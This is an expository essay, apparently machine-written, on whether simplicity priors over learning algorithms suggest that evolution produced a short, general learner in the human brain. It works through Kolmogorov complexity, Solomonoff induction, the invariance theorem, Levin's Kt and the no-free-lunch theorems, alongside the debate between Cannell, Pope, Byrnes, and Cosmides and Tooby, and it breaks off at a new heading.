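# Simplicity priors over learning algorithms and the case for simple general learners in nature

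## The argument from simplicity to a general learner in nature

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system's later behaviour or predictions in response to data. Every human brain runs at least one. Some researchers think the brain's algorithm is short and general, and builds vision, language, planning and most other abilities from years of experience. Others think natural selection built in many of these abilities separately, each with its own machinery.

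The case for the short, general learner comes partly from experiments on brains and animals and partly from an argument about simplicity. The argument is that a blind search through all possible learning procedures finds short ones far more easily than long ones, and some short ones are powerful learners. Evolution was a blind search, so it probably found one of these.

Most of the people who argue this way want to know how hard it is to build a machine that thinks. If the human mind develops from a simple procedure and a lot of data, engineers may need only a similar procedure and similar data. If it is a large collection of special-purpose mechanisms, they may have to rebuild the collection piece by piece. Some investors are funding work based on the first possibility. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, an extract from a Wired story of June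 2026, describes a start-up called Flourish, which promises to match the human brain in computing capacity, learning efficiency and power use.

### Two levels of search

Every learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner has seen that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves and must predict its value at 0. The rule "return the input" predicts 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the same three observations but predicts 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one in nineteen of them gives any particular answer for 0, so the data alone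 cannot determine the answer. Most people pick the first rule because it seems simpler, and that preference is an inductive bias.

A person's biases come partly from earlier learning, but the earliest learning needed biases too, and those came from evolution. So there are two searches, one inside the other. The outer search selects the learning algorithm. Natural selection does this by changing genes, and an engineer by changing code. The inner search is within-lifetime learning, which the selected algorithm carries out in one individual. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope (2022) calls this a bi-level optimisation process, in which evolution optimises over genes, the genes specify a learning process, and that process shapes what a person thinks and wants.

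In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) explains how people come to like ice cream. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection spread reward circuits that respond to those foods. When these circuits are active, they make an animal more inclined to repeat what it has just done. When a child today eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the child wants more of it next time. The genes contain nothing about ice cream, which did not exist when selection shaped them. The outer search produced the reward circuits and the way they change behaviour, while the child's own learning produced the taste for ice cream.

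In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, compares the genome to the code for training a program to play Pac-Man, a childhood to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. He compares natural selection to the programmers who wrote the code.

The outer search needs a bias as much as the inner one. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired from birth to compute one of the functions from 0–18 to 0–18. Each day brings one number, and only creatures that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, and the fourth is new. If the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survived the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth, and one in nineteen lives. If the first generation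 contained more of the functions that simple circuits can compute, many more live. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution resembles the second case, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. However, their creatures do not learn, so extending the result to brains requires assuming that variation favours simple learners as it favours simple reflexes.

### The two rival hypotheses and the ground between them

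Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) defines the "universal learning hypothesis" as the view that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. On his account, only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits are innate. In its usual, slightly weaker form, the universal learner hypothesis holds that people acquire most of their mental abilities through one general learning system and are born with few.

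Evolved modularity is the view that the mind consists largely of innate mechanisms, each specialised for a problem our ancestors faced. Its best-known defenders are the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby. *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) starts from the premise that different problems need different solutions, so two specialised mechanisms work better than one compromise between them. For example, they write that a woman who used her taste preferences in food to choose a mate would choose a very strange one.

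They then give three reasons why a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept its owner alive and fertile. First, learning by trial and error needs a definition of error, which differs between domains. Sex with kin is an error, for example, and so is refusing to help kin. Second, some facts that matter for reproduction cannot be observed within one lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when the helper's reproductive loss is less than the relative's reproductive gain multiplied by their degree of relatedness, which is one half for a full brother. A person cannot tell from what she sees or feels whether she has helped her brother by the right amount, and her relatives have their own reasons to teach her a different rule. Third, a system with no built-in guidance has to evaluate every alternative it can define, and the number of alternatives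 rises very rapidly as problems get larger.

These reasons count against a mind with only general mechanisms, but Cannell's hypothesis keeps the reward machinery innate. Separate rewards for food, sex and company can give one learning procedure separate definitions of error. The point about kin is harder to answer. If no experience teaches people how much to help their kin, the genome has to encode that information, perhaps in whatever makes people fond of those they grew up with. The more such information the rewards contain, the longer their specification becomes, even if the learning procedure stays short. Combinatorial explosion threatens any learner that treats all alternatives alike, but an inductive bias makes a learner favour some alternatives over others. Experiments are needed to determine whether a general bias narrows the alternatives enough, given the experience a child actually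 gets. Cosmides and Tooby themselves accept that some mechanisms may be general, provided they work within a larger set of specialised ones.

Most writers on the question fall somewhere between the two camps. Pope is close to Cannell, but says his view "isn't blank slatism". He argues that a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up among people would come to value different things because its reward circuits differ. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the rest, including the brainstem, does not. *Two subsystems*, the next essay in his series, calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, puts more weight on the second part. It proposes that evolution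 built many highly specific cost functions (measures of how badly the brain is doing), which train different areas of cortex to learn what an animal needs in its niche.

*Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) combines "a compact general inductive bias" with an inborn grasp of how objects move and how space, time and number are related. One commenter on Cannell's essay proposed that specialised modules handle most tasks and that any general learner is an inefficient fall-back for when they fail. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky went further, holding that intelligence comes from a large society of different processes and not from "any single, perfect principle".

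A single scale from "learned" to "innate" combines two different quantities, how much of the brain starts out untrained and how much innate information it contains. Byrnes's figure measures only the first, as a share of the brain's tissue. A large untrained cortex could still have a complicated design, and he counts any randomly initialised learning algorithm as learning from scratch, however complicated. A brainstem of modest size could hold most of the innate information.

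### How Cannell and Pope argue

Cannell thinks two considerations together strongly favour the universal learner, though he says they are difficult to quantify. First, each extra bit of genetic code takes energy to copy, over the vast number of cell divisions in an organism's life. Second, designs with low code complexity are "exponentially easier to find". He grants that preloading the brain with innate algorithms has a huge advantage when those algorithms are useful often enough.

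Suppose an idealised search writes specifications by tossing a coin for each bit. Its chance of hitting a particular specification falls exponentially with length, halving with every added bit. It hits a particular 100-bit specification once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average, and a particular 110-bit one 1,024 times less often. Natural selection instead modifies designs that already work, and it can reach a long design through a series of short additions if each addition brings a net benefit.

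Cannell also needs the premise that a universal learner is among the short designs. He argues by analogy that the simplest possible Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, is quite simple, so the simplest universal learning machine is "also probably quite simple". This is a conjecture, which he illustrates with two neural networks of the time that learned to control a memory store. He also writes that practical universal learners are too complex to reduce to a few lines of mathematics, and that a designer can always build innate abilities into the learner's starting assumptions.

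Pope argues from machine learning, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end humanity. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that humans are not fully general minds, since they run and throw better than they program. Pope replied that evolution gave people a learning process and then biased it towards abilities that mattered for survival, and that the most powerful and scalable learning processes "are also simple and general". His example is the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. Engineers developed it for language, but with almost no changes it learned to recognise images, process audio and move through game environments. A search that rewards success in one domain can therefore produce a learner that works in many, and Pope thinks this happened to our ancestors.

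Pope also argues that brains and leading AI systems both build a model of the world mainly by predicting their own input, with a smaller amount of learning from reward. He thinks evolution and AI research arrived at similar processes because few others work as well. The strength of that inference depends on how alike the two are and how independently they arose. Yudkowsky had suggested that natural selection finds simpler solutions than gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, because so little information passes through the genome. Pope does not rely on this idea. He considers the comparison probably invalid, because evolution adjusted a learning process, whereas gradient descent adjusts the mind that results from one.

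### What "simple" and "general" describe

Pope's reply to Yudkowsky depends on which of three things is supposed to be simple, because a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

| What "simple" may describe | In a human | In an artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rule | How connections between neurons change with experience | How the training code updates the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it |
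| The whole initial system | Everything innate: brain regions, wiring, cell types, reward circuits, reflexes and the learning rule | All the training code: the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule |
| The trained mind | An adult's knowledge, skills and habits | The weights after training |

Everyone in this debate agrees that the trained mind is complex. Byrnes observes that a program for labelling photographs is horrifically complicated, because it has to capture the shapes and colours of things like trucks, while the algorithm that trained it works by simple, general principles. The dispute is over whether the whole initial system is simple. A one-line learning rule would do little to support the argument if it needed a million lines of wiring plan and reward function to work in a child.

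Writers also differ on how short a simple algorithm must be. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, leans towards the view that a simple set of principles underlies human thought, but he does not expect anyone to write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines of code or fewer. A genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so the initial system is certainly simple compared with the adult brain. The genome could still specify a great many innate modules.

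"General" needs the same care, because people often take it to mean "universal". In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis said that brains are general in the sense that an architecture like theirs could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

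LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in every computable environment, which humans cannot do. They argue that humans also lack Hassabis's kind of generality, because human memory, time and attention are finite. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, who is weak compared with an ordinary chess program.

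No finite learner is universal. The "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse on others, and Goyal and Bengio conclude from them in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) that no completely general-purpose learning algorithm exists. But the argument from simplicity requires only a learner that succeeds across many unlike domains without a separate mechanism for each. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can solve a wide range of problems. Chess is weak evidence about whether humans are such learners. LeCun himself says people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of moves, and a perfectly general learner with a small memory would have the same trouble.

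### The argument in five steps

The argument below combines reasoning from Cannell and Pope, neither of whom sets it out in order. "Specification" here means the description of the whole initial system.

1. Short specifications have an advantage in the space of possible learning systems: a search comes across them more often than long ones.
2. Some short specifications are capable general learners.
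3. Evolution's search shares this bias towards short specifications.
4. Artificial learners show that simple, general procedures suffice for human-like abilities.
5. So the human learning process is probably simple and general.

Cannell supplies most of the first three steps, and Pope most of the fourth.

Steps 1 and 2 are partly mathematical. Step 1 depends on how one measures the length of a specification, and a different description language can change which designs have short specifications. Step 2 requires proofs about small learning programs, or actual examples of them. A proof that a short program learns well in principle may not show how long it takes, and an animal has to learn quickly enough to survive.

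Even if both steps hold, they do not yet favour a general learner over a modular mind. Among designs that keep an animal alive, the general learner must also be shorter than the modular one, or nearly as short. If it is 20 bits shorter, the coin-tossing search produces it about a million times as often. But simplicity affects which designs appear much more than which ones last, because selection can quickly overturn an advantage of that size. Once both designs exist, a modular one that leaves one per cent more offspring per generation makes up a factor of a million in about 1,400 generations.

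For this reason the argument depends most on step 3, which Cosmides and Tooby dispute. They see no principled reason for parsimony to be a design criterion for the mind, since selection responds only to function. They also see no reason for chance processes in evolution to favour simple, general designs. This second claim is open to question, because Ebtekar and colleagues describe a way in which chance could favour simple circuits before selection begins. Evidence on step 3 comes from genome size and content, models of how mutations turn into traits, and experiments in which researchers examine the learning algorithms found by a computer search.

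Artificial learners provide evidence on step 4. This includes the transformer and the longer history of the field, in which general neural networks replaced methods built for single tasks, such as sorting documents by topic or detecting edges in images. That record is good evidence that general procedures can somehow reach human-like abilities. But large language models are trained on far more text than any child hears, so studies that give a machine roughly the experience of a child or an animal are the better test of whether a simple procedure suffices under human conditions.

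Step 5 moves from what would suffice to what evolution produced, and brains and animals provide direct evidence about this. When experimenters rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that tissue took on some of the organisation of visual cortex, which suggests that different areas learn in a common way. But many mammals stand and move about within hours of birth, before they have had much chance to learn.

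## How a simplicity prior over learning algorithms is defined

The argument from simplicity starts with the claim that blind search finds short specifications far more often than long ones. Stating this precisely requires a measure of length and a rule that turns lengths into probabilities. The usual measure comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s.

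### From description length to probability

Compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand digits picked at random. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that a one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program that prints the random digits has to contain more or less all of them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

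K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and p ranges over its programs. When the definition is applied to a learning algorithm, x is a complete specification of that algorithm, such as its source code.

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length. But ruling out all the shorter programs is impossible in general, because some of them run for a very long time and no procedure can always tell whether they will ever output x. Estimates of a learner's complexity are therefore upper bounds.

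A program of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ. This weight comes from feeding random bits to a machine whose programs are prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The machine reads one bit at a time and runs a program as soon as it has read all of it. Suppose its only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111. If a fair coin supplies the bits, the machine runs the first program half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the other two an eighth of the time each. In general, a program of L bits runs only if the first L tosses match it, which has probability 2⁻ᴸ. Since no program begins another, the same tosses can never produce two of them, so the probabilities add up to at most one. Without the prefix-free condition, every bit string could be a program, and the sum would grow without limit because the strings of each length would add one to it.

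Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the same weights differently, by padding every program with arbitrary bits to a common length, say 100 bits, and treating all 2¹⁰⁰ strings as equally likely. A 10-bit program begins 2⁹⁰ of these strings, but a 90-bit program begins only 2¹⁰. Short programs therefore get more weight without any initial preference for simplicity, because they leave more of the string free to vary. When several programs produce the same behaviour, their weights add up, so a behaviour with many implementations gets more weight than its shortest program alone would give it.

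### A prior over learners and a learner's own prior

Solomonoff induction, a better-known theory, uses the same weights for a different purpose. Solomonoff wanted a universal prediction method, which Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) describes, to a first approximation, as one that performs well in all cases. In this theory, a single learner considers every computable process that might be generating its data. It gives each process ν the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾, predicts by taking the weighted average of their predictions, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

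Hutter proves a limit on this learner's total error. If a 1,000-bit program generates an infinite sequence, the probabilities the learner gives to wrong symbols add up to at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, over the whole sequence. The limit is proportional to the program's length, so it is lower when a simpler process generates the data.

In the argument about evolution, the weights describe how often a search produces each learning algorithm. No learner assigns these weights, whereas in Solomonoff induction a learner assigns weights to hypotheses about the world.

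How simple a learner is to specify is separate from how strongly it favours simple patterns. A 200-bit program might learn by favouring complicated patterns, and a learner that strongly favours simple ones might take a million bits to specify. Hutter's guarantee applies to a learner that already has a simplicity prior, so it doesn't show whether blind search would ever find one.

A neural network's bias toward simple functions can also be confused with the simplicity of the learning algorithm. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and looked at which function it computed. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression method. This is evidence about the bias a network brings to its data, but it does not measure how many bits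 it takes to specify the network and its training procedure.

### Short programs need not be useful

A program that always gives the next symbol a probability of one half might be 50 bits long. If a capable general learner is 10,000 bits long, the shorter program gets 2⁹⁹⁵⁰ times as much weight. A prior that depends only on length puts most of its weight on short programs like this that learn nothing. The argument therefore works only if each program's weight is also multiplied by some measure of its performance.

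A simple way to do this is to discard every design that fails to keep an animal alive and compare the weights of the rest. A more gradual way comes from the mathematics of Solomonoff induction. Every hypothesis about the data can also serve as a predictor, so Solomonoff's learner is equivalent to a weighted pool of predictors. After each observation, the learner multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights.

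In such a pool, the 50-bit program's weight halves at every observation, before rescaling. If the general learner typically gives a probability of about 0.71 to the symbol that comes next, it gains half a bit on the 50-bit program with each observation, and their weights become equal after 19,900 observations. If the general learner did no better than chance for the first 5,000 observations, it would need 24,900.

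Natural selection resembles this process because it multiplies the number of animals carrying a design by how well they reproduce. But a real population contains only the designs that mutation has already produced, whereas Solomonoff's pool contains every predictor from the start, each with some weight, however tiny. If the chance of producing a design is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and no series of useful smaller steps leads to it, it will never appear, however well it would have performed.

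### A general learner against a set of modules

Suppose, for illustration, that a general learner takes 10,000 bits to specify, that a specialised module for one domain takes 1,000, and that either arrangement would serve an animal equally well. If the animal has to cope with 20 domains, the modules take 20,000 bits in total, and the prior favours the general learner by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With only 5 domains, the modules take 5,000 bits, and the prior favours them by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. The prior favours neither at 10 domains, where both take 10,000 bits.

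| Case | General learner (bits) | Modules (bits) | Favoured design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 domains | 10,000 | 20,000 | Learner, by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 domains | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| 5 domains | 10,000 | 5,000 | Modules, by 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| 20 domains, and the learner needs a 300-bit reward for each | 16,000 | 20,000 | Learner, by 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 20 domains, and the modules have 600 bits in common | 10,000 | 8,600 | Modules, by 2¹⁴⁰⁰ |
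| 20 domains, in a language where the learner takes 20,000 bits more | 30,000 | 20,000 | Modules, by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Cosmides and Tooby point out that error means something different in each domain, which suggests that a general learner needs a separate reward for each. If every reward takes 300 bits, the learner still takes fewer bits than the modules at 20 domains, but the break-even point rises from 10 domains to between 14 and 15. The modules may also overlap. If they all share 600 of their 1,000 bits, the specification needs to contain those 600 only once. Twenty modules then take 600 + 20 × 400 = 8,600 bits, which is less than the learner takes.

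Whether a simplicity prior favors one general learner over many specialized modules depends on how many distinct problems there are and how much their solutions have in common. Believers in evolved modularity think there are many problems, but the prior penalizes a large number of unrelated modules. They can answer that the modules are variations on a common plan.

All these figures assume a search that starts from nothing, while evolution starts from an existing animal. The right quantity for evolution is therefore conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as an extra input. Hutter uses it to let a predictor take background knowledge into account. If y is the genome of an animal that already has 20 modules, adding another takes about 1,000 bits, while replacing them all with a general learner takes up to 10,000. The prior then favours adding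 the module by a factor of up to about 2⁹⁰⁰⁰. If the animal already has a general learner, handling a new domain requires 300 bits or fewer. In both cases the prior favours extending what the lineage already has, so the outcome may depend heavily on whether modules or a general learner came first.

### The choice of reference language

The last row of the table changes only the reference language, the language used to measure length. The animal and its problems stay the same. Suppose the original language has a built-in instruction for the learner's main operation and the new one does not, so spelling the operation out adds 20,000 bits to the learner's description. If the modules' description happens to stay the same length, the prior now favours the modules by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, whereas before it favoured the learner by that factor.

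The standard response to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter that runs on V and executes programs written for U. If the interpreter is I bits long, V can output any x by running it on U's shortest program for x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + I. The same reasoning works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

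The constant does not depend on x, but it can be large. In the example, the learner's description can be 20,000 bits longer without violating the theorem, as long as the interpreter is at least 20,000 bits long. Because weights fall exponentially with length, a constant of 20,000 bits becomes a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in probability.

Sterkenburg writes that "up to a constant" is "not innocuous", because the constant's importance depends on whether one chooses the machines or the sequence first. For two fixed machines, the constant becomes a negligible share of the total as the sequences get longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. A learning algorithm is a single finite specification, so comparing learners with modules falls under the second case.

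Rathmanner and Hutter accept that every string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They regard such machines as pathological, like a computer with one long arbitrary number built into its hardware. They propose allowing only natural machines, and suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

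It is also unclear how short an interpreter has to be. Hutter suggests that a constant of 100 is reasonable, and perhaps even 2³⁰. A constant of 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, may not matter in a theory about endless streams of data, but it is far longer than any design in the table.

An argument about evolution can avoid part of this problem because it does not need a language that is natural for all purposes. Evolution's reference language is development, the process that turns genes into brains, and biologists can investigate what is short in it. An algorithm's shortness in a programming language is therefore weak evidence that it is short in evolution's language. The code that trains a neural network is short partly because it calls large libraries, and the invariance theorem does not guarantee that the same procedure is short in DNA.

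### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg thinks that even if everyone agreed on a language, it would still be unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes to the success of Solomonoff's method.

The method is attractive because its predictions converge on the truth whenever the data come from a computable process, and Sterkenburg's argument concerns this property. The predictions converge because the method gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, so enough data can always bring the true one to the top. Any positive weights with a finite sum would do, even if hypotheses of about a million bits got the most. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that feeding the machine bits from a biased coin produces the same family of predictors. A program's weight then depends on its mix of zeros and ones as well as its length, and the neat link with simplicity disappears.

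Hutter could answer that weights affect how long convergence takes. His limit on the total error is proportional to K(μ), the complexity of the true process μ, and he shows that no other reasonable prior improves on this by more than a constant. This is an advantage for anyone who expects the world to be simple. But the constant again depends on the language, so the advantage is clear only when the amount of data is much larger than the constant.

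Sterkenburg's doubt about whether simplicity makes predictions reliable affects only part of the evolutionary argument. Blind search could still produce short designs more often than long ones even if he is right, because that claim is about how candidates arise. But his argument does undercut the use of Solomonoff's theorems as a reason to expect short learners to be good ones.

### Neth's dilemma

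Solomonoff induction has two old problems. Its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and no computer can calculate them. Defenders usually answer the first problem by saying that predictors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, and the second by saying that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2023) argues that defenders cannot give both answers, because the approximations need not come to agree.

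The trouble arises because every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern, which follows from a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The ideal predictors agree in the limit because each of them learns every computable pattern, but no one can run them. Two computable approximations fail to learn different patterns, and if the data follow a pattern that neither can learn, their predictions may differ forever. So a defender who wants predictors that someone can run has to accept that their differences may be permanent.

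Earlier work by defenders suggests a reply. On the choice of machine, Hutter says that a predictor should start with all existing scientific knowledge. Placing that knowledge before the new data makes the whole sequence very long, so the choice between reasonable machines affects the predictions much less. This helps in practice because it applies to the data people actually have and does not rely on an infinite limit. However, Hutter's point concerns the ideal predictor, and Neth objects that a computable substitute may not behave the same way.

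On computability, Hutter quotes Solomonoff's description of the method as a "gold standard" that real systems can aim at. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. No computer will ever search the full tree of possible games, but programs that search small parts of it and estimate the rest have beaten the world champion. They also describe a working approximation called context tree weighting, which averages over a class of simple predictors and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The number of predictors grows doubly exponentially with the length of context they use, but a single data structure makes it possible to compute the exact average quickly.

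Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate the ideal does not exclude any computable predictor. For any such predictor, one can choose a universal machine and resource limits that make it count as an approximation. A defender of the advice needs further reasons for preferring one machine to another, and Sterkenburg thinks those will look like reasons for a particular inductive bias.

These replies defend the theory as a guide for people who already share a reasonable language, but they do not show that the choice of language stops mattering for a predictor that can run in practice. Every brain is such a predictor, so we cannot base a theory of evolved learners on the limit in which different languages agree.

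### How many trials selection needs

Learning theorists have another argument about short descriptions, which relies on counting rather than Solomonoff's prior. Suppose a selector tests a finite set H of learning systems on m learning tasks, drawn independently from the same source, and keeps one that passes every test. A system is bad if it would fail more than a fraction ε of all tasks.

A bad system passes one test with a probability below 1 − ε, and all m tests with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). The chance that any bad system in the set has a perfect record is therefore below |H| × exp(−εm), where |H| is the number of systems. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

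m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives enough trials for 99 per cent confidence that the chosen system will pass at least 90 per cent of new tasks. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ specifications of 1,000 bits, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so the formula gives about 7,000 trials. For specifications of a million bits, it gives about 7 million. The number of trials grows only in proportion to length, which is a much milder penalty than the prior's halving of a design's weight with every bit. A selector may succeed with fewer trials than the formula gives.

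The proof does not depend on simplicity, since any other set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ systems would need the same number of trials. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, agree that such results do not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they give a practical reason to start with short descriptions. Length cannot fall below zero, so a searcher who knows nothing about the target can begin with the shortest descriptions and raise the limit until the set contains one that works.

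Evolution breaks most of the assumptions in the proof. Its trials are not independent, so a thousand young animals in the same drought provide much less evidence than a thousand in unrelated conditions. Its tasks also do not come from a fixed source. Our distant ancestors never had to write software, so a good record on their tasks does not guarantee success at programming. Animals with excellent designs die by accident, and selection favours whatever does better than its current rivals, even if its record is imperfect. New variants also keep arising, and a recent one has faced few of the trials that its ancestors passed. The figures of 7,000 and 7 million therefore cannot be read as numbers of generations or lives.

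### Priors that also charge for running time

Length alone ignores how long a program takes to run. Leonid Levin, who put Solomonoff's theory on a rigorous footing, proposed a measure that counts both:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Each doubling of the running time adds as much to a program's Kt score as one extra bit of length. Using the logarithm of the running time suits a search that divides its computing time among programs according to their weights. A program of L bits that needs t steps gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ, so it finishes after about 2ᴸ × t total steps. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program that runs for long enough eventually scores higher than one that has already finished. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior similarly approximates Solomonoff's distribution while limiting the time available.

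Penalizing running time can change which learner ranks first. A third design could be a 1,000-bit program that learns by trying every program of up to 20,000 bits. Like the lengths, the running times below are illustrative.

| Design | Length (bits) | Running time (steps) | Length + log₂ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 1,000 | 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 21,000 |
| Efficient general learner | 10,000 | 2⁵⁰ | 10,050 |
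| 20 modules | 20,000 | 2⁴⁰ | 20,040 |

Exhaustive search ranks first by a wide margin if the prior counts only program length, but if it also counts running time, the efficient learner ranks first and exhaustive search last. This matters because the shortest general learners that theorists can describe tend to work by exhaustive search, which is too slow for any animal to use.

Levin's penalty for running time is still too lenient for an animal. Running a thousand times slower adds only about 10 bits, but an animal that took a thousand times longer to notice a predator would be killed. If the animal had a strict deadline of 2⁴⁵ steps, the efficient learner in the table would miss it and the prior would favour the modules. But a prior that rewarded only speed would favour a lookup table of stored answers, which responds at once and cannot deal with anything new.

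Levin's measure also counts computation steps, not how much experience a learner needs. A learner could process each observation instantly and still need ten years of observations before it could feed itself. Neither its length nor its running time would include the care its parents had to provide until then.

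## Proofs about how simple a general learner can be

The second step of the argument from simplicity holds that some short specifications are capable general learners. Several theorems that seem to count against this claim restrict short, general learners less than people often suppose. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner beats every other on all problems, and a later result sets a minimum length for any learner that can master all simple patterns.

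### No free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds, disliked them all, and must predict whether it will like the other two. There are four possible combinations of answers. The table shows how many mistakes three learners make in each case.

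| True answers for the two untried bowls | Learner guesses "bad" for both | Learner guesses "tasty" for both | Learner guesses "bad", then "tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first learner expects new bowls to resemble old ones and the second expects the opposite, but both average one mistake in two guesses. Every other learner does too, whatever the first six bowls tasted like.

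David Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states the general result, which he first published in the 1990s. If all functions from cases to answers are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. The answers a learner has seen then carry no information about the others, so any guess is right with probability 1/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers to each case. The expected error is therefore (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, which is one half for the oatmeal and 18/19 for the earlier example of functions on the numbers from 0 to 18.

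Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who have the same favourite learning methods. Both test the methods on data held back from training, but one then uses the method that did best and the other uses the method that did worst. Averaged over all problems, their predictions are equally good.

These theorems support neither side in the dispute about human minds, although people often cite them as a reason to build specialised learners. A collection of modules also turns data into predictions, so it is a learning algorithm and has the same average error as any other. A specialised learner beats a general one only if its biases suit the problems it actually encounters better than the general learner's do.

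The assumption that all problems are equally likely is also strange, because it describes a world in which learning is impossible. Someone who had seen a million 1s in a row would have to treat 0 and 1 as equally likely to come next. Almost every problem in such a world has no pattern, since at most one bit string in 512 has a description 10 or more bits shorter than the string.

Wolpert uses the uniform distribution to compare algorithms, not to describe the real world. He points out that the algorithms also tie when averaged over all possible distributions of problems, so even someone who rejects the uniform distribution needs a reason to think that the real one suits their preferred algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average just repeats the questionable assumption, now about distributions instead of problems, and that Wolpert should be the one to justify it. They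 accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging, which is that every algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds.

### A bias towards simple problems

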